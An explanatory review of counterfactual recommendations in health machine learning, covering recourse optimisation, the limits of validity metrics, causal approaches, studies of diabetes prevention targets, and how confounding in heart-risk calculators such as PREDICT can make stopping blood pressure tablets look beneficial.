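# Counterfactual health advice: whether model-suggested changes to diet, exercise or medication are feasible, sustainable and safe for patients

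## What a counterfactual recommendation is and what it must get right

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a model's inputs that would change its prediction for one person. If a model classes a man as at high risk of type 2 diabetes, the explanation might be that it would have classed him as low risk if his fasting glucose had been 106 instead of 118. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as a way for organisations to give people reasons for an automated decision without disclosing the model. They intended the explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their behaviour to get a different one next time.

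Health researchers and companies are mostly interested in using counterfactuals to change behaviour. They build tools that present a patient's counterfactual as advice, such as to walk more, eat less carbohydrate or take more insulin. This advice is called a counterfactual recommendation. The term also covers a simulated alternative future, such as a forecast of a patient's glucose in three months if she walked 8,000 steps a day. Computer scientists study the general problem as algorithmic recourse. Most of their examples concern loans, where a rejected applicant wants to know what would reverse the decision, but the mathematics is the same for a diabetes score.

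A counterfactual can be a good explanation and still be useless as a recommendation (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025, *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*). For example, a physician can learn something about a classifier by seeing which change in an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, would have led to a different diagnosis. But the patient cannot act on this, because people cannot change their ECG at will.

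### The optimisation

Most methods start from the same problem. Let $x$ be the patient's measurements, $h$ the model and $x'$ a candidate alternative. The method solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x), \quad x' \in \mathcal{P}, \quad x'_j = x_j \text{ for each fixed feature } j.$$

The solution is the input closest to the patient's own that the model places in the desired class. The function $d$ measures closeness. The optional set $\mathcal{P}$ limits the search to plausible inputs, excluding combinations that rarely occur in real data. The last condition keeps features the patient cannot change, such as age, at their present values. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe much of the literature as variations on this problem with different distances, models and search algorithms.

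The distance needs some care because the features come in different units. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the people in the data from the median value, and adding up the results:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

A change then counts as small if people in the data commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, so the recommendation can be stated in a short sentence.

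In one demonstration, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on eight measurements to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage, then asked what would have to be different for each woman to score 0.5. For one woman, the answer began "If your 2-Hour serum insulin level was 154.3". This is the concentration of insulin in the blood two hours after a test drink of glucose, and she would have no obvious way to act on the answer because the method used no causal model. Wachter and colleagues thought accurate causal models were extremely hard to build and unnecessary for an explanation to be useful, but they acknowledged that medical professionals choosing an intervention might want one.

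### A score with two features

An invented example shows how much room the optimisation leaves. Suppose a diabetes score takes fasting glucose $G$ in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and daily steps $S$ in thousands, and computes

$$R = G - 4S.$$

The model classes anyone with $R$ above 90 as high risk and everyone else as low risk. A patient has a fasting glucose of 118 and walks 4,000 steps a day, so $R = 118 - 16 = 102$. He needs to lower $R$ by 12 to be classed as low risk. Here are four ways to do it, with distances calculated for two sets of training data. The MAD for glucose is 10 mg/dL in both sets, but the MAD for steps is 2,000 in one and 3,000 in the other.

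| Change | Glucose | Steps | Score | Distance (steps MAD 2,000) | Distance (steps MAD 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower glucose only | 106 | 4,000 | 90 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| More steps only | 118 | 7,000 | 90 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Some of each | 112 | 5,500 | 90 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| Many more steps, higher glucose | 122 | 8,000 | 90 | 2.40 | 1.73 |

All four flip the prediction, and so does every other point on the line $G - 4S = 90$. With the first set of data, the nearest counterfactual is a lower glucose, which is a biomarker rather than an action the patient can take. With the second, it is 3,000 more steps. The two columns describe the same patient and differ only in how much other people's step counts vary. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) raised this objection about lenders. One lender's data might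 make 5,000 dollars of income equivalent to an extra year in a job, and a competitor's might make it 10,000, so the same applicant could get different explanations for reasons unrelated to them.

In the last row, the prediction improves while the patient's glucose gets worse. A search over inputs can return odd combinations like this if nobody forbids them. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary patient who, to reach a low predicted risk of diabetes, has to cut his blood sugar by 0.5 grams per litre and eat 50 grams more carbohydrate. They add a penalty for changing any feature outside a list that the patient understands. The same patient is then told to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kilograms. This advice is easier to follow, but the penalty does not address whether it would lower his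 actual risk.

### What the usual measures count

Researchers usually grade counterfactuals on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Validity is the one they lean on most. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives the standard formula,

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{|\{c \in C : f(c) \neq f(x)\}|}{k},$$

where $C$ is the set of distinct counterfactuals, $k$ is the number that the method generated and $f$ is the model. The four rows of the table score 100%. Since $f$ is often the very model that the method set out to flip, a high validity mainly confirms that the search worked. A researcher can compute it without any patient having done anything.

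Proximity, the distance $d$, is used as a proxy for effort, but it is a poor one. An extra 3,000 steps is roughly half an hour's walk, which is pleasant for one patient and unrealistic for another with bad knees or two jobs, though $d$ is the same for both. Barocas and colleagues note that the burden of a change varies between people and includes the time it takes. Someone who could qualify for a loan by waiting six months does not need advice to spend those months on gruelling work for a raise.

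Sparsity counts how many features change, and fewer is better because people can take in a short list. But changing one feature can require many actions. Lowering body mass index, for example, can mean changing several hundred meals. One action can also change several features. A new job raises income but resets length of employment to zero, so an applicant who follows the advice to earn more may still be rejected. A short explanation also leaves out what the person must *not* change. A patient told only to take more steps may well start eating more after walking, and a score that included diet could end up unchanged.

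A recommendation should also be plausible, meaning that the altered profile resembles real people in the data. In a footnote, Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausible, which they use to mean believable, from feasible, which means possible to do. Many men the patient's age have a fasting glucose of 106, but many of them may never have had a higher one, so their existence isn't evidence that he can lower his from 118 to 106.

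None of these four measures allows for the imprecision one would expect when patients follow advice. In the example, a patient who averages 6,900 steps instead of 7,000 scores 90.4 and stays in the high-risk class, because the nearest counterfactual is by construction right on the boundary. Chukwu and colleagues tested how well counterfactuals from four published methods tolerate small deviations, using recorded heart and epilepsy signals. They added random noise to the original recordings and to the counterfactuals and checked whether the classifier still gave the right class. On one ECG dataset, noise at 0.4 of the signal's own spread reduced validity to below 0.4 for two of the methods, while the original recordings stayed above 0.65 at three times that noise. Because the tests used perturbed signals rather than patients who missed their targets, the figures are little guide to how often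 advice would fail in practice. They do suggest that a validity score computed on exact values is optimistic.

### Changing the prediction and changing health

The optimisation treats each feature as if it could change independently, but features of the body affect one another. Karimi and colleagues base their criticism of counterfactual advice on this problem. Their example is an applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and a bank balance of 25,000, facing a bank that lends when salary plus five times the balance reaches 225,000. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of 30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of 10,000 dollars also adds 3,000 dollars to the balance, and the two changes together reach the threshold. By their measure, the raise takes about half the effort.

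The same goes for the man with the diabetes score. If every extra 1,000 steps a day lowered his fasting glucose by 2 mg/dL, then 6,000 steps would bring his glucose to 114 and his score to $114 - 24 = 90$. Following the advice to reach 7,000 would mean walking 3,000 extra steps a day when 2,000 would be enough.

To take such effects into account, Karimi and colleagues search over actions instead of inputs. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. The method first works out the background conditions that would produce this person's actual values. It then changes the equation for whatever the person acts on and recalculates every variable that depends on it. Of the actions that flip the prediction, it selects the one that takes the least effort. On a German credit dataset, the ordinary counterfactual actions for 50 rejected applicants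 took on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with one type of model and 65% more with another. The form of the action also matters. A dose of insulin adds to what is in the blood but does not switch off the body's own regulation of it, so a model that simply set insulin to a new value would get the consequences wrong.

These methods all still aim to flip the output of $h$. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, use an example from the pandemic to show what can go wrong. A hospital uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, with symptoms among the inputs. A visitor with a cough takes cough drops and stops coughing, so the model reclassifies the visitor as low risk and the hospital admits them, though they are still infected. Coughing is an effect of the infection, so suppressing it changes the prediction without treating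 the disease. Karimi's causal method can give the same bad advice because it accounts for the causal links among the inputs, but the problem it solves doesn't include the infection.

König and colleagues call a flipped prediction acceptance and a real change in the outcome improvement, and they put improvement into the constraint:

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y = 1 \mid do(a), x) \geq \gamma.$$

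Here $Y = 1$ is the good outcome (not infected) and $\gamma$ is the confidence the designer requires. The notation $do(a)$ means that the person takes action $a$, rather than happening to have those values already. The solution can then involve only causes of the outcome. In the Covid example, it would be vaccination.

They compared the approaches on four datasets with known causal equations, using 200 simulated individuals in each of ten runs. In three of the datasets, including one modelled on a real Covid screening tool, some inputs were effects of the outcome. On these three, both the ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi's causal recourse got people accepted at the intended rates, but almost no one's actual outcome improved. In the fourth dataset every input was a cause of the outcome, so recommendations could not game the prediction by changing an effect. Causal recourse improved outcomes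 there for only about half the people, because it stops as soon as the predicted probability passes 0.5. The improvement-focused recommendations worked on all four datasets but required more effort from the person.

König and colleagues conclude that "guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible". They assumed that this knowledge was correct, and they concede that it is rarely available in practice. Their less demanding version still needs a diagram of what causes what and no unmeasured confounding, conditions that are hard to meet with health data. In the invented score, steps might predict diabetes partly because people with painful joints or heart failure walk less and also develop diabetes more often. If so, reaching 7,000 steps would change the patient's score by 12 points but change his risk by less than the score implies, possibly by nothing. Some statistical models do estimate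 a person's risk under a stated action, but ordinary risk scores do not.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, find that recourse methods still typically optimise for the prediction alone. They add that if many people follow advice of the cough-drop kind, the model becomes less accurate, its owner retrains it, and the advice no longer changes even the prediction. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) contains a proof that advice can remain valid after retraining if it avoids acting on effects of the outcome. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) leaves out causal modelling as too difficult for data with many variables and relies instead on whether the classifier's prediction changes.

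### Four questions

Before a patient acts on a counterfactual, somebody ought to be able to answer these:

1. Would the change improve this person's health?
2. Can this person make the change?
3. Can they keep it up for as long as the benefit requires?
4. Could acting on it hurt them?

A recommendation that meets one of these requirements may still fail another. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a counterfactual algorithm that tells an 80-year-old with a heart condition to take up intensive outdoor running to lower the risk of diabetes. More exercise might lower that risk, but the running might also kill the patient, and the optimisation ignores that danger unless a designer adds a term for it. Another example fails before safety becomes a question, because the nearest counterfactual for an overweight young patient is to exercise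 *less*. The paper proposes rules to screen out such results. These should catch the absurd cases that someone has anticipated, but may miss others.

The standard formulation cannot easily express whether a patient keeps up a change, because $x$ and $x'$ carry no dates. Chukwu and colleagues give the example of a person with type 2 diabetes whose counterfactual is to eat less carbohydrate at a particular moment. That meal affects the next glucose reading and later ones, so a method cannot sensibly alter one point in the series and leave the rest unchanged. The patient also changes over months. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) object that existing methods treat the person as a fixed unit, when the hidden conditions behind the first prediction may have shifted by the time of the second. For example, a patient who starts walking in spring may have a new prescription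 or a bad back by autumn.

Developers often say that their method changes only actionable features, but this gives limited assurance that patients can follow its recommendations. The label means that the method may alter the feature, and a designer usually assigns it once for everybody. Health datasets may also contain few features that patients can change directly. Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations*, sorted the features of several public datasets by whether a person could change them. In a diabetes dataset, one of the eight features was directly changeable and four more were changeable only by acting on something else. In a heart disease dataset, none of the 13 features was directly changeable. If a designer marks resting blood pressure as actionable anyway, the patient gets a target blood pressure but isn't told how to reach it.

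Asking patients what they can change is an obvious improvement. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) have people state beforehand which features they cannot change and how hard it would be to change the others. The search then changes only the remaining features. In tests on synthetic and real datasets, ruling out the impossible features could substantially lower both validity and plausibility. For some people, no change they could make would flip the prediction. Some of the validity reported for methods without such limits therefore seems to come from recommendations that the person could never have carried out.

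Even so, Budde and colleagues address only the second question, and only as people see it on the day they answer. Few features are more actionable than daily steps. A man with a diabetic foot ulcer can truthfully say he is able to walk another 3,000 steps a day, but the walking may keep the ulcer from healing.

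## Target values for preventing type 2 diabetes

*A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* (Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to turn counterfactuals into preventive advice for real patients. Its "minimum viable" recommendations are the smallest changes in routine clinic measurements that would move a person out of the group at high risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers published two patients' targets in full and asked seven clinicians for their opinions of the targets.

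The data came from Canadian primary care records for 2002 to 2015. The high-risk group was 2,791 patients who later received a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The low-risk group was another 2,791, picked at random from about 58,000 patients who had no such diagnosis in that period. For each patient, the researchers averaged the readings taken between six years and one year before the diagnosis or the last visit. The method held age, sex and any diagnosis of hypertension fixed. It could change the other seven inputs, all of them biomarkers: fasting glucose, body mass index (BMI), systolic blood pressure, triglycerides (a type of blood fat), and total, LDL and HDL cholesterol.

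### Two regions and a search

The classifier draws a closed region around each group. In a transformed version of the data, each region is a sphere with centre $a$ and radius $R$. Training keeps the spheres small while enclosing as much of the right group, and as little of the other, as it can. Patients who fall clearly into neither region stay unclassified. If region 1 is high risk and region 2 is low risk, the counterfactual for a patient $x$ solves

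$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - a_1 \rVert^2 \geq R_1^2, \quad \lVert x' - a_2 \rVert^2 \leq R_2^2,$$

with the two conditions checked in the transformed space. In words, it is the nearest point inside the low-risk region and outside the high-risk one.

Lenatti and colleagues looked for the minimum change by scattering 10,000 candidate points through the low-risk region and taking the one closest to the patient's current values. That is sparse for seven measurements, since a regular grid of 10,000 points would have fewer than four values for each. The change they found is therefore only the smallest among the candidates.

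The nearest points in the original low-risk region lay near its edge, so the targets required only small changes. The researchers worried that these changes might do little for a patient's risk, and that an ordinary fluctuation in glucose or blood pressure would return the patient to the high-risk group. They made the targets more demanding by shrinking the low-risk region until it contained fewer than 8% of the training patients who later developed diabetes. For a 63-year-old woman with a fasting glucose of 6.2 mmol/L (112 mg/dL) and a systolic pressure of 133 mmHg, the targets dropped from 5.3 and 124 to 4.5 and 114.

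The smaller region contained only 260 of the 837 low-risk patients in the test set, so most people who stayed free of diabetes would have missed the target. About 17% of the test patients inside the region still developed diabetes, compared with half of all patients in the dataset.

The search also failed more often with the smaller region, finding targets for only 882 of 1,361 patients (65%), compared with 731 of 734 with the original region. Lenatti and colleagues report that their method beat DiCE, a widely used counterfactual program that found targets for 62% of patients, but that comparison uses the original region. The version they prefer for patients found targets about as often as DiCE.

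### 59% accuracy and 100% validity

On the test patients, the original classifier was right 59% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. Yet every counterfactual was valid. The published error rates show what happened to each 100 test patients in the two groups:

| | In the high-risk region | In the low-risk region | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later developed diabetes | 41 | 36 | 23 |
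| Did not | 7 | 76 | 17 |

The 59% counts unclassified patients as errors. Excluding them, the classifier was right about 73% of the time, which still means a lot of mistakes. In their discussion, Lenatti and colleagues give its specificity, the share of low-risk patients it classes correctly, as 91%, but that figure is for the training patients. It was 76% for the test patients.

Unlike accuracy, validity does not depend on what happened to real people. The search considered only candidates inside the low-risk region, so validity would have been 100% even if the researchers had drawn the regions at random.

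The 36 patients in the top row went on to develop diabetes, but the classifier already counted them as low risk, so in a clinic they would have received no targets. Shrinking the region cut this figure to about 9 in 100.

### Two patients

These are the measurements and targets for the 63-year-old woman and a 55-year-old man, both with hypertension, using the smaller region. Glucose, cholesterol and triglycerides are in mmol/L.

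| | Woman, now | Woman, target | Man, now | Man, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | 6.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| BMI | 28.7 | 25 | 44.1 | 40 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 133 | 114 | 157 | 134 |
| LDL cholesterol | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| HDL cholesterol | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Triglycerides | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Total cholesterol | 4.9 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

The woman would have to lose about 13% of her body weight. If she is 1.65 metres tall, that means going from 78 to 68 kilograms. She would also have to cut her triglycerides by almost three-quarters.

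Her target lowers HDL cholesterol from 1.1 to 0.8, although Lenatti and colleagues give values above 1.3 as optimal for women. In their results, the median change for women with hypertension was instead a rise of 0.41. The optimisation penalises distance whichever direction a measurement moves in, so it can still select a nearby candidate with a worse HDL. At least a quarter of the women with hypertension had targets that lowered HDL by 0.22 or more, and at least a quarter of the women without hypertension had targets that raised BMI by 3 points or more.

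To reach his BMI target, the man would have to lose 9% of his weight, or 12 to 13 kilograms if he is 1.75 metres tall. His cholesterol targets are inconsistent. Total cholesterol consists of LDL, HDL and a remainder that doctors usually estimate from triglycerides. Under the targets, his LDL and HDL stay the same and his triglycerides fall, so his total should fall slightly, but its target is higher than his present value. The method treated the total as if it could change independently of its parts.

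### What seven clinicians thought

The seven clinicians were volunteers based in Canada. Two worked in primary care, and the others in endocrinology, surgery, health informatics, emergency medicine and dermatology. They did not know how the method worked.

All seven clinicians agreed that the woman's targets were reasonable for lowering her risk of diabetes, and they proposed a healthy diet and regular exercise to reach them. Lenatti and colleagues report no objection to the fall in HDL. All seven clinicians named BMI among the biomarkers that had mattered most to their judgements, and five named fasting glucose, but only two named HDL. A reviewer who concentrates on weight and glucose could easily miss a bad target for another biomarker.

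Four clinicians agreed with the man's targets and three disagreed, mainly because they thought a reduction of four BMI points was too small to lower the risk of someone with severe obesity. Lenatti and colleagues replied that this was still a 9% reduction, and that they were looking for the minimum changes a patient could make in a relatively short time. They accepted that later versions should draw on medical guidelines so that the changes are large enough to matter clinically. They also admitted that the questionnaire had set no time frame, so some clinicians may have been thinking of what the man should weigh in several years.

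This is a difficulty for any minimum viable recommendation, because the change should be small enough for the patient to make but large enough to help. The distance in the optimisation represents only how easy the change is to make. Shrinking the low-risk region was a crude way of also accounting for whether it helps.

The clinicians also estimated some patients' risk of diabetes from the same measurements, with mixed success. Three of the seven rated the risk as moderate or higher for an 84-year-old woman who developed diabetes within a year, and three did so for a 56-year-old man who did not. Two patients are too few to judge the clinicians by, but if clinicians cannot tell from these measurements who will develop diabetes, they probably cannot tell whether reaching particular values would prevent it either. Their agreement is better evidence that the targets look sensible than that meeting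 them would prevent diabetes.

Some of the clinicians' doubts were about whether patients could reach the targets. People with restricted mobility may be unable to exercise enough, and others may be unable to change their diet. Doctors can prescribe metformin to lower glucose, but Lenatti and colleagues note that it is inadvisable for patients with liver disease, kidney disease or heart failure. A patient with very high LDL cholesterol may need treatment for that before trying to prevent diabetes.

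They concluded that clinicians should decide whether the method suits a patient, and that patients should remain free to refuse. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to the clinician. The ten inputs do not include mobility, diet, kidney function or current medication, so the targets do not account for whether a patient can walk, for example.

### From a target to an action

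Even if the woman's doctor accepts all seven targets, the output does not specify what she should eat, how much she should exercise, which drugs she should take or when she should reach each value. Lenatti and colleagues call a variable controllable if medication, lifestyle changes or medical treatment can alter it, a much weaker requirement than being an action the patient can take.

The choice of action matters because different actions can produce the same value. She could lower her blood pressure by losing weight or by taking another tablet, but only losing weight would also lower her BMI. She could reach a BMI of 25 by eating less or by falling seriously ill. The classifier would place her in the same region in each case, although her risk of diabetes might be quite different. Its data also included no examples of people making these changes, because each patient contributed a single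 averaged record.

Lenatti and colleagues imagined a doctor basing a prevention plan on the targets and checking the patient's measurements over several visits, until the classifier placed the patient in the low-risk region. The plan would then stop at what König and colleagues call acceptance, meaning a favourable prediction from the model. The patient's health may not have improved to match, and in some trials treatment that improved a biomarker harmed patients. Lenatti and colleagues also suggested replacing a single distant target with a series of small steps, which might help patients keep going.

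A later example is even less useful to a patient. In *Towards Transparent and Accurate Diabetes Prediction Using Machine Learning*, Khokhar, Pentangelo and colleagues (2025) present a table of three counterfactuals as actionable advice to lower BMI and exercise more. The values appear to be on a standardised scale, where zero is the average, and the table omits the patient's starting values. A BMI of "0.24" could therefore be higher than before, lower or unchanged. BMI, physical activity and general health are identical in all three rows. The rows differ in high cholesterol, having had a cholesterol check, eating vegetables and having had a stroke, which a patient cannot change.

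### Filters and causal models

In the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual-based Recommendations for Prevention of High-Prevalence Chronic Diseases*, Lenatti (2026) acknowledges that such counterfactuals rely on associations that may be spurious, and that the resulting advice can be infeasible. Lenatti tries several remedies.

One is a filter, which Lenatti used when generating targets to lower the risk of cardiovascular disease in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The filter scored each set of targets on how close it was to the patient's own values and how closely it resembled real people in the target class, then discarded the worst. One discarded set would have raised a man's BMI from 32.1 to 37.7 and lowered his systolic pressure from 138 to 97. But another set passed with a total cholesterol of 3.2 and an LDL cholesterol of 4.5, which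 is impossible because LDL is part of the total.

The other remedies use causal models. Lenatti built a causal graph for type 2 diabetes from the records of 86,618 Canadian patients, with a physician reviewing the proposed links. The records did not include diet or exercise, so an unobserved variable stood in for such influences. The simulation then gave 7,730 patients the average improvement seen in the lifestyle group of the Diabetes Prevention Program, a large American trial: 6 kilograms of weight and 0.17 mmol/L of fasting glucose. (The 63-year-old woman's target in the 2022 paper was a fall of 1.7 mmol/L, ten times as much.)

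Before the simulated change, the model put 3,241 of these patients at high risk. Afterwards, 491 of them (15%) were clearly below the threshold. The model could not classify another 2,159, and counting them all as successes would raise the figure to 82%. The trial itself found a 48% to 66% reduction in new cases. The simulated range of 15% to 82% includes those figures but is too wide to be much help to a doctor advising one patient. The simulation also took the trial's weight loss as given, so it could not show which diet or exercise would produce it.

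A second causal model does recommend actions. Its equations describe how exercise, insulin and the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas affect glucose over five years. Lenatti ran it for many simulated people to find the least demanding exercise plan that would keep each one's glucose below the diabetic range. In one example, a 70-kilogram person exercises vigorously for 90 minutes once a week but is still heading for diabetes. If their insulin sensitivity is declining slowly, 90 minutes twice a week at 40% intensity is enough. If it is declining faster, they need three sessions a week at 70%. For some simulated people, no exercise plan works. Extra glucose readings at six months and a year help narrow down which case applies.

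This is much closer to advice, since it has a frequency, a duration and a date. But the people are simulated, and the equations do not account for age, sex or diet. Lenatti calls for clinical trials to test the plans, and notes that patients may not follow them for lack of motivation or money.

The third approach returns to targets like those of 2022, but uses the causal graph to adjust each measurement when its causes change. Lenatti compared it with DiCE on 56 patients with prediabetes, whose glucose was raised but below the diabetic range. The causal targets agreed with the expected directions of cause and effect about 91% of the time, against 72% for DiCE. They were also far harder to reach, requiring an average fall in BMI of 11 to 12 points, compared with 3 to 10 for DiCE. Patients in the dataset who progressed to diabetes had a median BMI of about 32, so a fall of 11 to 12 points would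 mean losing roughly a third of their weight. Even the strictest limits on the search allowed a BMI as low as 15, which is severely underweight.

Under those limits, between 62% and 71% of the causal counterfactuals also changed whether the patient had COPD, a lung disease. The rules allowed patients to acquire a chronic disease but not to recover from one, and only about 6% of those who progressed to diabetes had COPD to begin with. Most of these counterfactuals must therefore have given the patient COPD while bringing glucose to normal. Errors in the estimated causal equations may explain this. Evidently, a target can be consistent with a causal graph without being feasible or even desirable.

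Some of the targets also raised LDL cholesterol, which is normally a change for the worse. Lenatti attributes this to statins, drugs that lower LDL. Of the patients who progressed to diabetes, 44% were taking cholesterol-lowering medication, compared with 33% of those whose glucose returned to normal. So low LDL in the records was partly a sign that a doctor had already found a problem and was treating it. A patient who followed the higher target could reach it by stopping their statins.

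## Heart-risk calculators that seem to advise stopping blood pressure tablets

The PREDICT calculator estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, over the next five years. About a third of general practices in New Zealand use it. According to *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients aged 30 to 74, who had 15,386 cardiovascular events. Its inputs include age, smoking, systolic blood pressure, the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol, and whether the patient takes blood pressure tablets.

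Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give the example of a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure tablets, and has a systolic pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 1.1. Her estimated risk is 11%. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%.

They use the example as a warning, since nobody should conclude that she would be healthier without the tablets. But a counterfactual search could easily return advice to stop them. Suppose a clinic wants the smallest change that would bring her risk below 10%. Her age is fixed, and her blood pressure and cholesterol ratio are already so low that changing them would help little. That leaves smoking and the tablets. Counterfactual programs commonly count a change to any yes/no input as one step, so quitting smoking and stopping the tablets count as equally small changes. Stopping the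 tablets lowers her calculated risk to 8%, which is low enough. For a woman with the same score who did not smoke, stopping the tablets might be the only option left.

Stopping the tablets would probably make a heart attack or stroke more likely, yet this recommendation does well on all the usual measures. It flips the prediction, changes only one feature and produces a plausible profile, because most patients in the PREDICT data do not take blood pressure tablets. It is also unusually easy to follow, since stopping is free, takes no time and is something she could keep up for life.

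A designer could prevent the search from changing medication, but then it could not suggest starting tablets, which may be the most useful advice for an untreated patient with high blood pressure. Allowing the change doesn't help such a patient either, because the model predicts a higher risk for people who take the tablets.

### How a helpful drug comes to look harmful

Van Geloven and colleagues think confounding is the most likely explanation. Doctors prescribe the tablets to people whose blood pressure has been high, and high blood pressure causes cardiovascular disease. PREDICT includes the patient's current pressure but not earlier episodes of hypertension, so the medication input partly serves as a proxy for those episodes.

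A made-up example can reproduce the woman's two figures. It has 1,000 women with the same inputs apart from the tablets, and it assumes that the tablets cut risk by a quarter for everyone who takes them.

| | On tablets | Not on tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Years of high blood pressure | 500 women, 60 events (12%) | No women (risk would be 16%) |
| No such history | 100 women, 6 events (6%) | 400 women, 32 events (8%) |
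| All | 600 women, 66 events (11%) | 400 women, 32 events (8%) |

The tablets help women with and without a history of high blood pressure. But the model has no record of that history, so it can learn only the totals in the bottom row. If a woman with a long history stopped her tablets, her risk would rise from 12% to 16%. A larger dataset would only give more precise estimates of the same misleading totals.

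Some researchers try to avoid this problem by fitting a model to untreated patients only. In the PREDICT example this would again give about 8%, because untreated people differ from people deciding whether to stop treatment. The reverse mistake is also common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung bypass machine. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, yet 11 aimed mainly to help doctors decide whether to start it.

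### Other ways a prediction can mislead

The way people enter a dataset can also create a false link between an action and an outcome. During the pandemic, researchers built models of covid-19 infection from phone apps in which volunteers recorded their activities and whether they were infected. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine such a model with exercise as an input. If inactive people were more likely to use the app, and so were people who had symptoms or had met someone infected, many of the active people in the data would be there because they had reason to think they were infected. Exercise would then seem to raise the risk of infection, and the counterfactual recommendation would be to exercise less.

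That part of the example is hypothetical, but they also discuss a real cancer model based on UK Biobank, a health study that enrolled only 5.5% of the people it invited. The model's developers suggested that dentists could use its estimates of head and neck cancer risk to discuss smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise with patients. Better-off people were more likely to join the study, and the same may be true of people with biological risk factors. If so, some of the link between lifestyle and cancer in the data could come from who volunteered. Advice to stop smoking would still be good, but the model might overestimate or underestimate the benefit.

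Another fault arises when a model's inputs include consequences of the action. In an analysis of more than 17 million adults on OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying British health records, current smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers whose other inputs were the same. The researchers warned against interpreting this causally, but policymakers at first thought that smoking was protective, and France almost excluded smokers from its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

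The other inputs included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. The model therefore compared smokers with non-smokers whose lungs were equally diseased, which hides some of smoking's harm. The comparison may also be distorted because non-smokers with respiratory disease must have got it some other way, for example through a genetic susceptibility, which might also make them more likely to die of covid-19. A counterfactual search that changed only the smoking input would make the same comparison.

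Leaving treatment out of a model altogether causes different problems. Researchers developed models to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, hoping to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. One algorithm rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because hospitals often gave them intensive care, which they would have missed if doctors had relied on the prediction and sent them home.

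QRISK3, a British calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk, is a less obvious case. General practitioners use it to decide when to offer statins, usually once the risk reaches 10%. Its developers did not account for people in the data who started taking statins during the study. The estimate is therefore a patient's risk under the usual care of the time, including the chance of being given a statin later. A patient could score just under 10%, and so not be offered a statin, partly because similar patients went on to take them.

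Testing a model's accuracy may not reveal the harm. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that correctly predicts short survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors might withhold palliative radiotherapy because they think these patients won't live long enough to benefit, although fast-growing tumours are more susceptible to it. The patients would then die sooner, and the model would still look accurate.

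### Predicting risk under a stated action

What a patient needs is a prediction under intervention, an estimate of their risk if they took a particular action. Let $X$ be the patient's characteristics, $A$ the treatment and $Y$ the outcome. An ordinary model that includes treatment estimates

$$E[Y \mid A=a, X],$$

the average outcome among people with these characteristics who happened to have treatment $a$. A prediction under intervention instead estimates

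$$E[Y(a) \mid X],$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome a person would have under treatment $a$, whether or not they actually received it.

Half of the 1,000 invented women have a history of high blood pressure. If all 1,000 stopped taking tablets, their average risk would be 12%, halfway between 16% and 8%. If they all took tablets, it would be 9%, halfway between 12% and 6%. The ordinary model gives 8% without tablets and 11% with them, which wrongly makes stopping look safer.

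The two quantities are equal if the other inputs account for every common cause of treatment and outcome, none of those inputs is a consequence of the treatment, and the way people were selected for the dataset has not created a false link. Random assignment removes the common causes, so trials are the best source of such predictions. But most trials are too small to give separate estimates for many kinds of patient, and their strict entry criteria exclude many of the people who later use a calculator.

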